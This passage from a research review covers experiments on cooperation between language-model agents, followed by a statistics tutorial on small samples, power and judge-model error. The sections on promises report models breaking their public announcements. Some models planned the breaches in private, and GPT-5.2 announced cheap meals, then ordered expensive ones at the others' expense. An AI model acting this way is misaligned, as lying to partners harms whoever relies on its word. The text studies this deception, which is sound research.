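If the partner cooperates, the agent earns 2 by cooperating and 3 − M by defecting. If the partner defects, the agent earns M by cooperating and 1 by defecting. When M exceeds 1, the agent earns more by cooperating in both cases, so it has reason to cooperate even if it doesn't trust its partner or expect another round.

When both players cooperate, the two payments cancel out and each player earns 2. A player receives a net payment only when it cooperates and the other defects. If M is between 1 and 2, this payment covers the cooperator's cost and still leaves the defector with more than the 1 point it would have had without help. If M is above 2, the defector pays more than the help was worth, so part of the payment is a fine.

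A self-interested agent should sign this contract, since both players then earn 2 instead of 1. After signing, it should also cooperate, even if it would never repay a favour voluntarily. Cooperation under a contract is therefore weak evidence of reciprocity, as is sharing for a bonus.

### Comparing contracts with repetition and reputation

In CoopEval, Tewolde and colleagues tested every mechanism with the same six models and four dilemmas. Every combination of models played three times, making more than 50,000 decisions in total. They always prompted the agents to maximise their own points. The repetition and reputation mechanisms used δ = 0.8.

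One way to enforce a commitment is to use a mediator, a program that moves on behalf of any player who delegates to it. In the prisoner's dilemma, a good mediator cooperates if both players delegate and defects if only one does. An agent that delegates then earns 2 if its partner also delegates and at least 1 if the partner doesn't.

To form a contract, each agent proposes a whole number for each action. A player who chooses an action collects that amount from the others if the number is positive, or pays it to them if it is negative. The agents vote by approving as many proposals as they like, and the program selects the one with the most approvals. The contract takes effect only if every player then signs it. Agents choose a mediator by the same kind of vote.

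The four dilemmas included the traveler's dilemma, in which two players each claim 2 to 5 points. If the claims match, both players receive that amount. Otherwise the lower claimant gets its claim plus 2, and the other gets the lower claim minus 2. The table gives average points in each game, with the payoffs from universal defection and universal cooperation in the headings. The last column averages the games on a scale where universal defection is 0 and universal cooperation is 1:

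| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma (1 to 2) | Public goods (1 to 1.5) | Traveler's dilemma (2 to 5) | Trust game (4 to 10) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.10 | 1.02 | 2.19 | 4.56 | 0.072 |
| Repetition | 1.77 | 1.17 | 3.08 | 9.31 | 0.587 |
| Reputation, partner's history | 1.41 | 1.09 | 2.12 | 8.00 | 0.321 |
| Reputation, also earlier partners' histories | 1.36 | 1.05 | 2.07 | 6.55 | 0.227 |
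| Mediation | 1.83 | 1.24 | 4.00 | 8.83 | 0.695 |
| Contracts | 1.84 | 1.44 | 4.13 | 8.67 | 0.801 |

Contracts have the highest combined score, but almost all of their lead over mediation comes from the public goods game. The payoffs in that game imply that agents contributed 88% of the time with contracts, 47% with mediation and 33% with repetition. A contract can charge a free-rider without hurting the third player.

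Tewolde suggests that contracts may work well because they make the new incentives explicit, while reputation requires an agent to interpret a history and predict what it implies. The result also depends on how the researchers implemented each mechanism. Their reputation systems showed agents raw histories and gave them no way to agree on a norm for judging one another, so a different reputation system might have done better.

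Contracts also divided the gains unevenly. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning had a combined score of 1.138, more than it would have earned from universal cooperation, because other agents paid it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.557. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have earned if nobody had contributed, though its results varied greatly between repeats. Enforcement ensures that agents pay what they agreed to, even though the amount can be far from fair.

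Contracts did worse than all the other mechanisms in the stag hunt, an additional game where mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium. Agents averaged 4.33 of a possible 5 points with contracts and between 4.71 and 4.96 with the other mechanisms. The lower average came mostly from GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, for which the contracts may have been too complicated.

### Why repetition does best in the trust game

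Of the four dilemmas, the trust game is the most like help followed by repayment, because the investor gives the trustee money and the trustee can share the earnings. Repetition came first in this game with 9.31 points, ahead of mediation with 8.83 and contracts with 8.67.

One reason is that a good contract is harder to write for this game. A trustee gains $10 by keeping everything when the investor has added the extra $4, so the reward for sharing plus any fine for keeping must total at least $10, compared with just over 1 point in the prisoner's dilemma. Claude's proposed contracts made cooperation stable in 83% of cases, while every other model's did so in only 50 to 67%. In the public goods game, where a reward of 1 point is enough, 94% of proposals made contributing at least as good as keeping the point, whatever the other players did.

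The weaker models account for much of the difference. GPT-4o averaged 9.06 points with repetition but 7.39 with contracts, and Qwen averaged 9.26 with repetition but 6.14 with contracts. Repetition let them cooperate without designing or evaluating a contract.

However, these averages reflect how often investors added the money, not how often trustees repaid them. The two players' payoffs total $20 if the investor adds the money, whether or not the trustee shares, and $8 if the investor doesn't. Contract payments only move money between the players, so the average payoff per player is always $4 plus $6 times the fraction of rounds in which the investor added the money. By this calculation, investors added it in about 89% of rounds with repetition and 78% with contracts. An investor with a fixed partner would probably have stopped adding money if the trustee never shared, so the 89% is indirect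 evidence that trustees often repaid. Direct evidence would be how often trustees split the money after investors added it.

### Did the agents reciprocate?

The agents that Tewolde and colleagues tested punished defectors but cooperated less with recent cooperators than with newcomers. Agents were newcomers only in the first round, so a general decline in cooperation over the episode could have lowered cooperation with recent cooperators even if the agents rewarded help. Comparing cooperators and newcomers in the same round would separate this decline from the agents' response to past help.

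Some agents also defected in the first round, before the other players had made any moves. With changing partners, all models except the two versions of Gemini free-rode in the public goods game or undercut their partner in the traveler's dilemma 50 to 100% of the time in that round. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often did so even when they would keep the same partners.

When agents saw only their partner's history, average payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma fell as the probability of another round (δ) rose, from 1.54 at δ = 0.7 to 1.41 at 0.8 and 1.32 at 0.9. This was unexpected, because a promise backed by reputation should be more credible when the future matters more. But a higher δ also gives later rounds more weight in the score, so a decline in cooperation over each episode could produce the same pattern.

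In their written reasoning, the agents rarely mentioned reciprocity and often looked for an equilibrium. They commonly considered trust and how to influence a partner under repetition and reputation, but almost never under contracts and mediation. This is consistent with a contract removing the need to trust a partner.

### Selection for higher payoffs

People who deploy agents may switch to models that earn more. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this by starting with equal numbers of all six models and increasing the share of the more successful ones over 1,000 steps:

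| Mechanism | Equal shares | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without a mechanism, selection removed GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated. With a mechanism, selection favoured models that cooperated successfully with one another, and the differences between mechanisms almost disappeared. In the trust game, repetition and contracts both ended very close to 10 points. The researchers did not run this test for reputation.

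These simulations reused the payoffs from the original games and changed only how common each model was. No model changed its behaviour, so the simulations show which models would spread, not whether an agent would learn to repay help. They also assume that everyone can switch to a better model, but agents that work for different owners may have to deal with whatever model the other side uses.

### Do agents keep promises that nobody enforces?

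*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether nine models would stick to their public announcements. Each prompt listed what the agent and the other players had announced, then asked for the agent's actual move. Each game lasted one round, the agent faced no penalty for breaking its word, and the prompt instructed it to maximise its payout. The tests covered every combination of announcements in six games, three with two actions and three in which players chose a number from 0 to 5.

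On average, the models broke their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. The researchers had written the announcements, including many that no sensible player would have made, so this rate doesn't necessarily show widespread dishonesty. A better baseline is an agent that ignores its own announcement, which would break it half the time in a two-action game and five times out of six in a six-action game, an average of 66.7% if every game counts equally.

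GPT-5-mini broke 66.7% of its announcements in groups of three, four and five, exactly the rate expected if its announcements had no effect on its moves. Qwen3-30B broke only 29.4%, so its announcements clearly influenced its moves. The other seven models ranged from 54.0% to 68.2%. For most models, then, announcements had some effect on moves, though usually a small one.

Models broke their announcements in 72.9% of the scenarios where they could gain without harming the group, but in only 38.4% of those where they could gain at the group's expense. A model used as a judge classified most of the agents' explanations as not acknowledging the broken promise. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models were mostly pursuing payoffs without reflection rather than deliberately deceiving. But the prompt asked for only brief reasoning, so an agent could have noticed the conflict without mentioning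 it.

### Promises that agents make themselves

In a second study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote their own announcements. Groups of five played the same six games for ten rounds. The models were GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6. In each round, an agent made a private plan, announced a move to the group, saw everyone's announcements and then chose its actual move. Afterwards it rated how much it trusted each of the others, and these ratings appeared in its next prompt. Each condition had twenty episodes.

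How often a model broke its announcements depended heavily on the game. In the weakest-link game, everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, so agents benefit from telling one another what they will do. Claude never broke an announcement in this game. GPT-5.2 broke 15.3% of its announcements there, but 96.7% in the diner's dilemma. This fits the theory that cheap talk is more informative when interests are aligned, although Llama was most honest in a game about sharing a fishing lake.

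The diner's dilemma works like a five-player prisoner's dilemma. Five diners split a bill equally, and each orders either a cheap meal, which costs $2 and is worth $5 to the diner, or an expensive one, which costs $8 and is worth $10. Ordering the cheap meal leaves a diner $3.80 worse off than ordering the expensive one, but saves each of the others $1.20. Each diner nets $3 if all order the cheap meal and $2 if all order the expensive one.

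GPT-5.2 agents typically announced that they would order the cheap meal and then ordered the expensive one. In all-Llama groups, agents broke 98.4% of their announcements by announcing the expensive meal and then ordering the cheap one. They earned $2.99 on average, nearly the most the group could get. Both models would seem dishonest if judged by how many promises they broke, but only GPT-5.2's broken promises hurt the other diners.

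In the conditions with the most broken promises, agents had already planned over 90% of the breaches in private. The prompt may have encouraged this, because it had separate questions for the agent's plan and its public announcement, and emphasized that the plan was private. An agent asked only for an announcement might have been less likely to think of lying.

Promises became more reliable over time in several games. In the diner's dilemma, Claude-only groups broke all of their announcements in the first round, 6% in the second, and 12% to 28% in later rounds. But an agent can also become honest by no longer promising to help. In mixed groups of Claude and GPT-5.2, nearly all the agents at first promised to order cheap meals but ordered expensive ones. By the fourth round they were truthfully announcing expensive meals. Their average trust rating rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 out of 5, while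 their payoff stayed at $2.

This experiment can't show whether agents make promises unasked, because everyone had to announce something. The announcements were also about a move in the same round, so none was a promise to repay help later.

### Receiving a promise and having made one

An agent that receives a promise may cooperate because it expects its partner to cooperate. The agent that made the promise may cooperate because it treats the promise as binding, or because the promise in its record makes cooperation a more likely continuation. When both agents announce their moves, either effect could explain a rise in cooperation.

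An experimenter can separate them by deciding at random who sends a promise:

| | Partner sends no promise | Partner promises to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent sends no promise** | Baseline | Effect of receiving a promise |
| **Agent promises to cooperate** | Effect of having made a promise | Both effects together |

Agents that choose to promise may be the ones that already intended to cooperate. To measure the effect of making a promise, the experimenter could randomly select some agents to write a promise in their own words and give the others a neutral message to write.

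*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* provides some evidence about whether having made a promise affects an agent's move. The agents were assigned announcements instead of writing their own, and the comparison with 66.7% measures how much these announcements affected their moves. The effect was small or absent for GPT-5-mini and large for Qwen3-30B. However, an assigned announcement may have less influence than one the agent wrote itself.

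The best evidence on how agents respond to promises seems to come from the mixed groups in *When Agents Lie*. In the diner's dilemma, a single Llama agent earned $0.82 among four GPT-5.2 agents, who averaged $2.37. Among four Claude agents, Llama earned $0.02 and the others $2.62. Shi and colleagues explain that Llama believed the others' promises to order cheap meals, whereas GPT-5.2 and Claude treated announcements as cheap talk.

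The results from the Llama-only groups count against this explanation. Agents in those groups announced expensive meals but ordered cheap ones, so they can't have been following one another's announcements. If the other diners in the mixed groups always ordered expensive meals, the payoffs imply that Llama ordered the cheap one in about 31% of rounds with GPT-5.2 and 52% with Claude, far less than the nearly 100% in Llama-only groups. Llama may instead tend to cooperate with anyone, but less often when others exploit it. Experimenters could test this by keeping the other diners' moves the same and changing only what they announce.

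### Promised repayment with and without enforcement

In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) tested promises that are closer to repayment. Two agents, Red and Blue, each cross a board of coloured squares and use up a chip of the matching colour for each move. Red starts with 14 red chips and Blue with 14 blue ones, and both have two green chips. An agent that reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left, while one that doesn't gets nothing.

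In one version, agents can promise to pay for some of each other's future moves. If Red pays for Blue's move first, Blue can save a chip by refusing to pay for Red's move later. An agent may therefore avoid a useful exchange because it would have to pay first and depend on the other to cooperate later, which economists call the hold-up problem.

Wyse and colleagues added three kinds of enforced contract. The first lists the squares each agent will pay for, and the program transfers the chips automatically. An agent scores zero if it has run out of chips to pay with. The second leaves the agreement in ordinary language, and at each turn a judge model reads the whole negotiation to decide whether the agreement covers the move. The third transfers up to 20 promised points to the other agent if the agent that promised them reaches the goal.

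The points contract is a direct promise of repayment. Suppose Red can reach the goal alone and finish with 70 points, while Blue is one red chip short and would score nothing. If Red gives Blue a chip, Red finishes with 65 points and Blue with 75. Red has no selfish reason to give up the chip without repayment, but it gains if Blue commits to giving it more than 5 points in return. Blue can do that and still finish well above zero, and the contract stops it from keeping all 75 points once it has reached the goal.

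Wyse and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on 80 boards. The agents did poorly on boards where only one of them needed help. Contracts the agents negotiated themselves could improve joint results more than ordinary trading did. Each model played only against a copy of itself, so the experiment can't show whether agents from different providers would interpret an agreement the same way.

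*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested five kinds of intervention, including communication and commitment devices, in 1,535 stories about high-stakes situations, such as two countries deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons. The interventions improved outcomes by up to 31%, and mediation worked best. This is compatible with the CoopEval results, because the stories involve only two players, and mediation and contracts were almost tied in CoopEval's two-player games.

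In stories structured as a prisoner's dilemma, Claude Opus 4.5 chose the action that was best for both sides 98% of the time without any intervention, while Grok 4.1 Fast did so 2% of the time. A promise could raise Claude's rate by at most two percentage points, so researchers who tested only Claude could wrongly conclude that promises have no effect.

### An early study of commitment devices

Research on enforced agreements between language-model agents goes back at least to *Get It Cooperating* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2024). In that study, GPT-4 agents could propose a payment that anyone who defected or contributed too little would owe the others. If the agents accepted the proposal, the program enforced it.

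| Game | Runs per condition | Total reward without contracts | Total reward with contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 10 | 20 | 60 |
| Public goods | 10 | 60 | 84 |
| Harvest | 5 | 10.32 | 13.72 |

In Harvest, agents collect apples that grow back faster when other apples are nearby, so picking too many too soon reduces everyone's later harvest. With contracts that penalised picking isolated apples, the supply lasted 18 rounds on average instead of 13. The gain is uncertain because each condition had only five runs, and the researchers do not report how much the runs varied.

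Agents contributed everything in 80% of the public goods runs with contracts. Enforcement applied only to agents that had agreed to a contract, so a single refusal could still undermine cooperation. In one run, an agent rejected the proposals and contributed nothing, and the others then copied it and gave up on contracts.

When Yan, Jiang and colleagues let the Harvest agents choose whom to contract with and for how long, the agents did worse. The models could follow a simple contract with one number to fill in, but struggled to design a more flexible one. Two years later, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B had similar trouble with contracts in CoopEval, but the stronger models usually proposed contracts that worked.

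## What a small pilot can show about a rate

Many of the experiments described so far ran each condition only three, five or ten times, because long games between language models take time and money. An invented pilot can show how much such numbers establish. Suppose a researcher runs forty episodes, ten under each of four prompts. In every episode a partner helps the agent once, and the agent then decides whether to send the partner a point:

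| Invented pilot | Agents that paid their helper | Exact 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, agent knows the game is ending | 0 of 10 | 0 to 31% | 0 to 28% |
| Plain prompt | 1 of 10 | 0.3 to 45% | 2 to 40% |
| Prompt with a group goal | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65% | 11 to 60% |
| Prompt with a norm of repayment | 5 of 10 | 19 to 81% | 24 to 76% |

The intervals support almost none of what the counts seem to show: that agents never repay when the game is about to end, that a group goal triples their repayment, and that a norm multiplies it by five.

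### Intervals for a single rate

A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true rate in 95% of repeated studies. The exact interval, also known as the Clopper-Pearson interval, includes every rate that is reasonably compatible with the count. For the 3 credits in 10, it runs from about 7% to 65%. If the true rate were 7%, a pilot of this size would produce three or more credits only about 2.5% of the time. If it were 65%, the pilot would produce three or fewer about as rarely.

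With 0 credits in 10, the lower end of the 95% interval is zero. The upper end is the repayment rate p at which ten agents would have a 2.5% chance of all failing to repay, so (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.025 and p is about 31%. An agent that repays one helper in four would still produce no credits in a pilot of ten about 6% of the time.

When an event has not occurred in n independent trials, the rule of three gives 3/n as an approximate 95% upper limit for its rate. This approximates the solution of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, using the fact that the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The rule puts the whole 5% chance of error on one side, so its limit is slightly lower than the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval. For ten episodes it gives 30%, compared with an exact one-sided limit of 26%, but it soon becomes accurate as the number of episodes grows. A researcher needs 59 episodes without a repayment to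 say that agents repay less than 5% of the time, and 299 to say that they repay less than 1% of the time.

Wilson's interval uses a normal approximation but works out the expected scatter separately for each candidate rate. For k credits in n episodes, it runs from

(k + 1.92)/(n + 3.84) − [1.96/(n + 3.84)] × √(k(n − k)/n + 0.96)

to the same expression with a plus sign in the middle. It is usually a little narrower than the exact interval, which guarantees at least 95% coverage and often delivers more.

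Most textbooks give a simpler formula, r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n), where r is the observed rate and n is the number of episodes. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this kind of interval for language-model evaluations, which often have hundreds or thousands of questions. The formula fails in the pilot because the sample is too small. For 1 credit in 10, the interval runs from an impossible −9% to 29%. For 0 in 10, it runs from 0 to 0, which would mean that ten episodes had proved that agents never repay.

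In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested the simple formula, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies for large samples. They simulated datasets of 3, 10, 30 and 100 results with known true rates and counted how often each method's interval contained the true rate. Even with 100 results, the simple 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer results it did so less often. The bootstrap, which draws new samples from the observed results, also did poorly. It can't help when all ten results are zero, because every new sample is also all zeros. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson's interval or a Bayesian one that starts by treating all rates as equally likely. For 0 in 10, the Bayesian interval ends at about 28%. Running more than ten episodes would matter much more than the choice between these methods.

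### Comparing two conditions

In the pilot, 1 agent in 10 paid under the plain prompt and 5 in 10 paid under the norm. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would split the six credits at least this unevenly. There are 38,760 ways to distribute six credits among twenty episodes, and 5,460 of them give a split at least as uneven as 1 to 5, in either direction. The two-sided p-value is therefore 0.14, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. With 1 credit under the plain prompt, the p-value would have fallen below 0.05 only if at least 7 agents in 10 had paid under the norm.

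An interval for the difference is more informative than the p-value. Newcombe's method of combining the two Wilson intervals gives an interval of roughly 0 to 68 percentage points for the effect of the norm. So the norm may do almost nothing, or it may turn an agent that rarely repays into one that usually does.

Fisher's test is conservative with small samples, as Bowyer and colleagues point out. Their Bayesian method, applied to the same twenty episodes, gives a 97% probability that the norm raised the rate. That figure depends on treating every combination of rates as equally likely beforehand. A researcher who has seen many prompt changes do nothing should start with a more sceptical prior, which would give a lower probability. With either method, the result justifies testing the norm again but gives little information about how strong its effect is.

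The pilot's four conditions also allow six pairwise comparisons. Only one, 0 in 10 against 5 in 10, has a p-value below 0.05 (p = 0.03). Its two prompts differ in both the norm and the announced ending, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of either. It is also the most extreme of the six comparisons. Holm's correction allows for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, which raises the smallest here to 0.20. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), a study of the prisoner's dilemma with 30 runs per condition, applies Holm's correction within groups of comparisons that the researchers chose in advance.

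### How many episodes a comparison needs

Power is the probability that a study will find a significant difference when a difference of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. Miller gives a general formula for the required sample, which for independent yes-or-no results reduces to

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

episodes per condition, where p₁ and p₂ are the true rates. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which combines the 5% significance threshold with the 80% power.

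| True rates | Episodes per condition |
|---|---|
| 10% and 50% | 17 |
| 30% and 50% | 90 |
| 10% and 30% | 59 |
| 10% and 20% | 196 |

Detecting a rise from 10% to 30% takes about 60 episodes per condition, or about 70 with Fisher's more cautious test. With the pilot's ten per condition, Fisher's test would detect such a rise only about 6% of the time. A non-significant result was nearly certain before the pilot began, so it is weak evidence about whether the norm works.

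Detecting a small change takes far fewer runs for a benchmark score than for a single yes-or-no decision, because each run's score averages many tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that about 9 runs per agent are enough to detect an improvement of 2 percentage points in a benchmark score, and 36 to detect 1 point. The scores typically varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. A single yes-or-no decision with a true rate of 30% has a standard deviation of 46 points, so nine runs are too few to detect a 2-point change.

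### Why a thousand decisions may be worth fifty

Collecting more decisions from each episode adds less information than it would if the decisions were independent, because agents in the same run share a history. Five runs with ten agents and twenty rounds provide 1,000 decisions. If these were independent, an observed rate of 30% would have a margin of error of about 3 points. But one early payment may encourage the other agents to pay, and one early refusal may discourage them for the rest of the game. In Vallinder and Hughes's donor game, for example, societies of Claude agents all started from the same prompt but ended up far apart.

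The within-run correlation, ρ, measures how much more alike two decisions are when they come from the same run than when they come from different runs. If each run contains m decisions, the variance of the average grows by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 200 decisions per run and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9. The 1,000 decisions therefore carry as much information as about 48 independent ones (1,000/20.9), and the margin of error is 13 points. Doubling the number of rounds to forty would raise the equivalent number of independent decisions only to 49, while doubling the number of runs would raise it to 96.

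*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested this kind of calculation on real evaluation results. In one test, a model answered 100 maths problems. The standard deviation of its score across draws of problems was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the 100 problems were variants of just ten templates. The simple formula, with ρ estimated from separate data, correctly predicted an increase but underestimated it by up to 21%. Most of the error came from drawing templates from a small fixed pool. The formula should fit game runs better, because researchers can always start another run rather than draw from a fixed pool.

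*Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) provides direct evidence on interacting agents. Eight copies of one model discussed a budget in pairs for thirty rounds and answered a short personality questionnaire before and after. Their answers changed more than those of copies that received the same private instructions but held no discussion. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a whole interacting group counts as one observation.

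That is the safe way to analyse such data, though the experiment supports it less directly than the title suggests. Copies that wrote alone for the same number of turns also changed their answers, and their difference from the copies that talked was not statistically significant. Agents in the same group can also all change their answers without becoming more alike. The within-run correlation between agents, which measures that similarity directly, ranged from −0.08 to 0.13. By the formula, eight agents are equivalent to about four independent ones at 0.13 and about eighteen at −0.08, though a negative estimate from so few groups may be noise. The correlation for decisions about credit could be quite different, and no published study appears to have measured it.

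### Analysing whole runs

The simplest remedy is to calculate one rate per run and treat those rates as the data. Suppose the five runs have credit rates of 10%, 20%, 25%, 35% and 60%. Their average is 30%, with a standard error of 8.5 points. With five values, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78 instead of 1.96, so the interval runs from 6% to 54%. An analyst who treated the 1,000 decisions as independent would report an interval of 27% to 33%. Yadav and colleagues based their intervals on the totals of their five runs per model, which avoids this mistake.

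The number of runs limits how small a p-value can be. A permutation test compares the observed difference with the differences that would result from relabelling the runs in every possible way. Three runs in each of two conditions allow only twenty relabellings, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. Zheng and colleagues ran into this limit in several of their comparisons. It would also apply to Tewolde and colleagues' three repeats if someone compared a single combination of models under two mechanisms. With five runs in each condition, the smallest possible p-value is 0.008.

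Resampling whole runs is another option, but it needs more than a handful of them. When Qiu applied it to programming tasks grouped by code repository, intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so 91% of the time with eight repositories, 82% with four, 53% with two and never with one. Five runs would have the same problem. Han and colleagues' resampling of whole pairs of agents was much more reliable because they had 200 pairs for each model and payoff scale.

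A multilevel model is worth the extra work when runs contain different numbers of decisions, or when decisions are nested in several layers, such as rounds within agents within runs. The model assumes that each run has its own credit rate and that these rates scatter around an overall average, and it estimates the average and the scatter together. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations with grouped questions, a Bayesian model of this kind was the only method with correct coverage at every sample size. But five runs provide little information about the scatter, so the result will depend heavily on the analyst's assumptions about it. It makes sense to try several assumptions and report how much the interval changes.

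Fifty nearly deterministic answers to one prompt, as in Pal and colleagues' study, are an extreme case of dependence. Miller advises against raising or lowering the randomness to get more convenient statistics, because this changes the behaviour under study.

### Missing, unreadable and miscoded answers

So far, every episode in the pilot has had one clear decision. If language models play the helpers too, some agents may never receive help. If only six of the ten agents under the announced ending received help, the result would be 0 in 6, and the upper limit would rise from 31% to 46%. Those six may also be unusual, since partners tend to help agents that have been generous themselves. A programmed partner that always helps avoids both problems.

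Unreadable replies create a different uncertainty. Suppose that two of the seven agents recorded as not paying under the group goal had given replies that the program couldn't interpret. The rate is 3/10 if the researcher counts those replies as refusals, 3/8 if the researcher drops them, and 5/10 if both agents meant to pay. Han and colleagues asked again up to twice and recorded a defection if the reply was still unreadable, a rule that can only lower the cooperation rate. They also required that no more than 2% of decisions in any collection run be filled in this way. In a pilot of ten, a single unreadable reply would exceed that limit, because it is 10% of the total.

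Payments are easy to count from the game's own record. Written credit is harder, and researchers often use a language model to decide whether a message credits a helper. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe how its mistakes distort a rate. Sensitivity is the share of real credits that the coder detects, and specificity is the share of other messages that it correctly leaves out. The coder will report

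observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

If the coder's sensitivity and specificity are both 90% and agents really give credit 10% of the time, the coder reports a rate of 18%, made up of 9% real credits and 9% false ones. At a true rate of 50%, it reports 50%, because the credits it misses and the false ones it adds cancel out. A real effect of 40 points, from 10% to 50%, therefore appears as 32 points.

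To correct the rate, Lee and colleagues solve the equation for the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For the observed 18%, this gives (0.18 + 0.90 − 1)/0.80 = 10%. The corrected estimate is less precise than one from a perfect coder, which would have a standard error of 3.9 percentage points with 60 episodes and a true rate of 10%. With the 90% coder, the standard error is about 7.8 points if the coder's error rates are estimated from 100 hand-labelled messages, half of them real credits.

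The correction fails if the coder's error rates differ between conditions. A norm of repayment may lead agents to write about owing and repaying even when they credit nobody. If that lowers the coder's specificity from 90% to 80%, the coder will report a rate of 27% instead of 18%. The true rate is still 10%, but the norm will seem to have raised it. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) similarly warns that researchers comparing models need to justify using one set of error rates for all of them.

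These errors can change conclusions. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) examined hypothesis tests run on text that language models had labelled. Even models with at least 70 billion parameters led to wrong conclusions 31% of the time, and good average accuracy didn't prevent this. For forty short episodes, the obvious solution is to have two people read all the messages without knowing which prompt produced them.

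### One wording and one model version

None of the intervals so far include the effect of wording, because every agent in a condition read the same prompt. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, found that layout alone can greatly change how often agents cooperate. They told agents in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma to be strategic and maximise their payoff, with the instructions formatted as a paragraph, a bullet list or a table. When GPT-5.2 played itself, its cooperation rate was 76 points lower with the bullet list than with the paragraph. The largest gap between formats was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Changing how the prompt displayed past rounds usually shifted GPT-5.2's rate by less than 10 points.

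Running more episodes with the same wording doesn't reduce this uncertainty. Suppose the average credit rate is 30%, and the true rate for individual wordings varies around it with a standard deviation of 15 points. An estimate of the average from sixty episodes with one wording has a standard error of 16 points, nearly all of it due to the choice of wording. Spreading the sixty episodes over six wordings reduces the standard error to about 8 points.

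Providers also update their models, sometimes without changing the name researchers use to call them. If the researcher runs the plain prompt one week and the norm the next, an update in between could account for the whole difference. Zheng and colleagues disclose in a footnote that, in their tests of DeepSeek, the groups that talked and the groups that didn't ran under different model identifiers, and that nobody recorded the exact versions. Running the conditions in random order over the same days takes no extra effort and prevents most of this confounding.

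### Stopping early and choosing measures afterwards

Adding ten more episodes after a p-value of 0.14 and testing again raises the chance of a false positive. If there is no real effect, testing at the 5% level after each of two equal batches, and stopping at the first significant result, gives a false positive about 8% of the time. With five batches, the rate is about 14%. These figures are for large samples. Fisher's test has a lower false-positive rate with small samples, but repeated testing raises it too. Adding episodes is reasonable if the researcher fixes the number of tests in advance and uses a stricter threshold for each.

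Choosing the measure after seeing the results has the same effect. The researcher could count payments, thanks, the number of points sent, payments in the first round or payments at any time. If there were no real effect and these five measures were independent, there would be a 23% chance that at least one was significant at the 5% level. In practice the measures overlap, so the chance would be lower, but a reader who sees only the chosen measure cannot work out how much lower.

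### Why small studies exaggerate

If the norm raises repayment from 10% to 30%, the true effect is 20 points. With ten episodes per condition, a difference must be at least 50 points to be significant by Fisher's test. The smallest significant results are 0 repayments against 5 and 5 against 10. Every significant pilot will therefore show an effect at least two and a half times the true one. The average effect across all significant results, weighted by their probability, is 55 points.

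*Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) calls this factor the exaggeration ratio. For normally distributed estimates, it is only 1.12 at 80% power and becomes a serious problem below about 50%. At very low power, a significant result may even have the wrong sign. One of the paper's examples is a study that reported a 17-point difference in voting preferences between women at different stages of the menstrual cycle, with a standard error of about 8 points. Gelman and Carlin argue from other research on elections that the true difference is unlikely to exceed 2 points. If it is 2 points, the study had 6% power, and a significant result would exaggerate the difference by a factor of 9.7 on average and have the wrong sign 24% of the time.

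The invented pilot has about the same power but hardly any risk of getting the sign of the effect wrong. Fisher's test is so strict at these low rates that if the norm had no effect and both rates were 10%, it would give a significant result only about 0.1% of the time. A significant pilot would therefore be decent evidence that the norm has an effect, but it would be useless for estimating the effect's size.

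This matters most when somebody uses the pilot to plan the next study. From the observed rates of 10% and 50%, they would conclude that 17 episodes per condition are enough. If the true rates are 10% and 30%, a study of that size has roughly one chance in three of detecting the difference, and if it does, it will exaggerate the effect again. Gelman and Carlin recommend taking the assumed effect from outside the data, for example from a review of earlier research, and trying a range of values. This is harder for credit between agents because there is little earlier research, and much of it has similarly small samples. The researcher can instead ask what difference would be worth knowing about, though Gelman and Carlin warn that this can also lead to assuming too large an effect.

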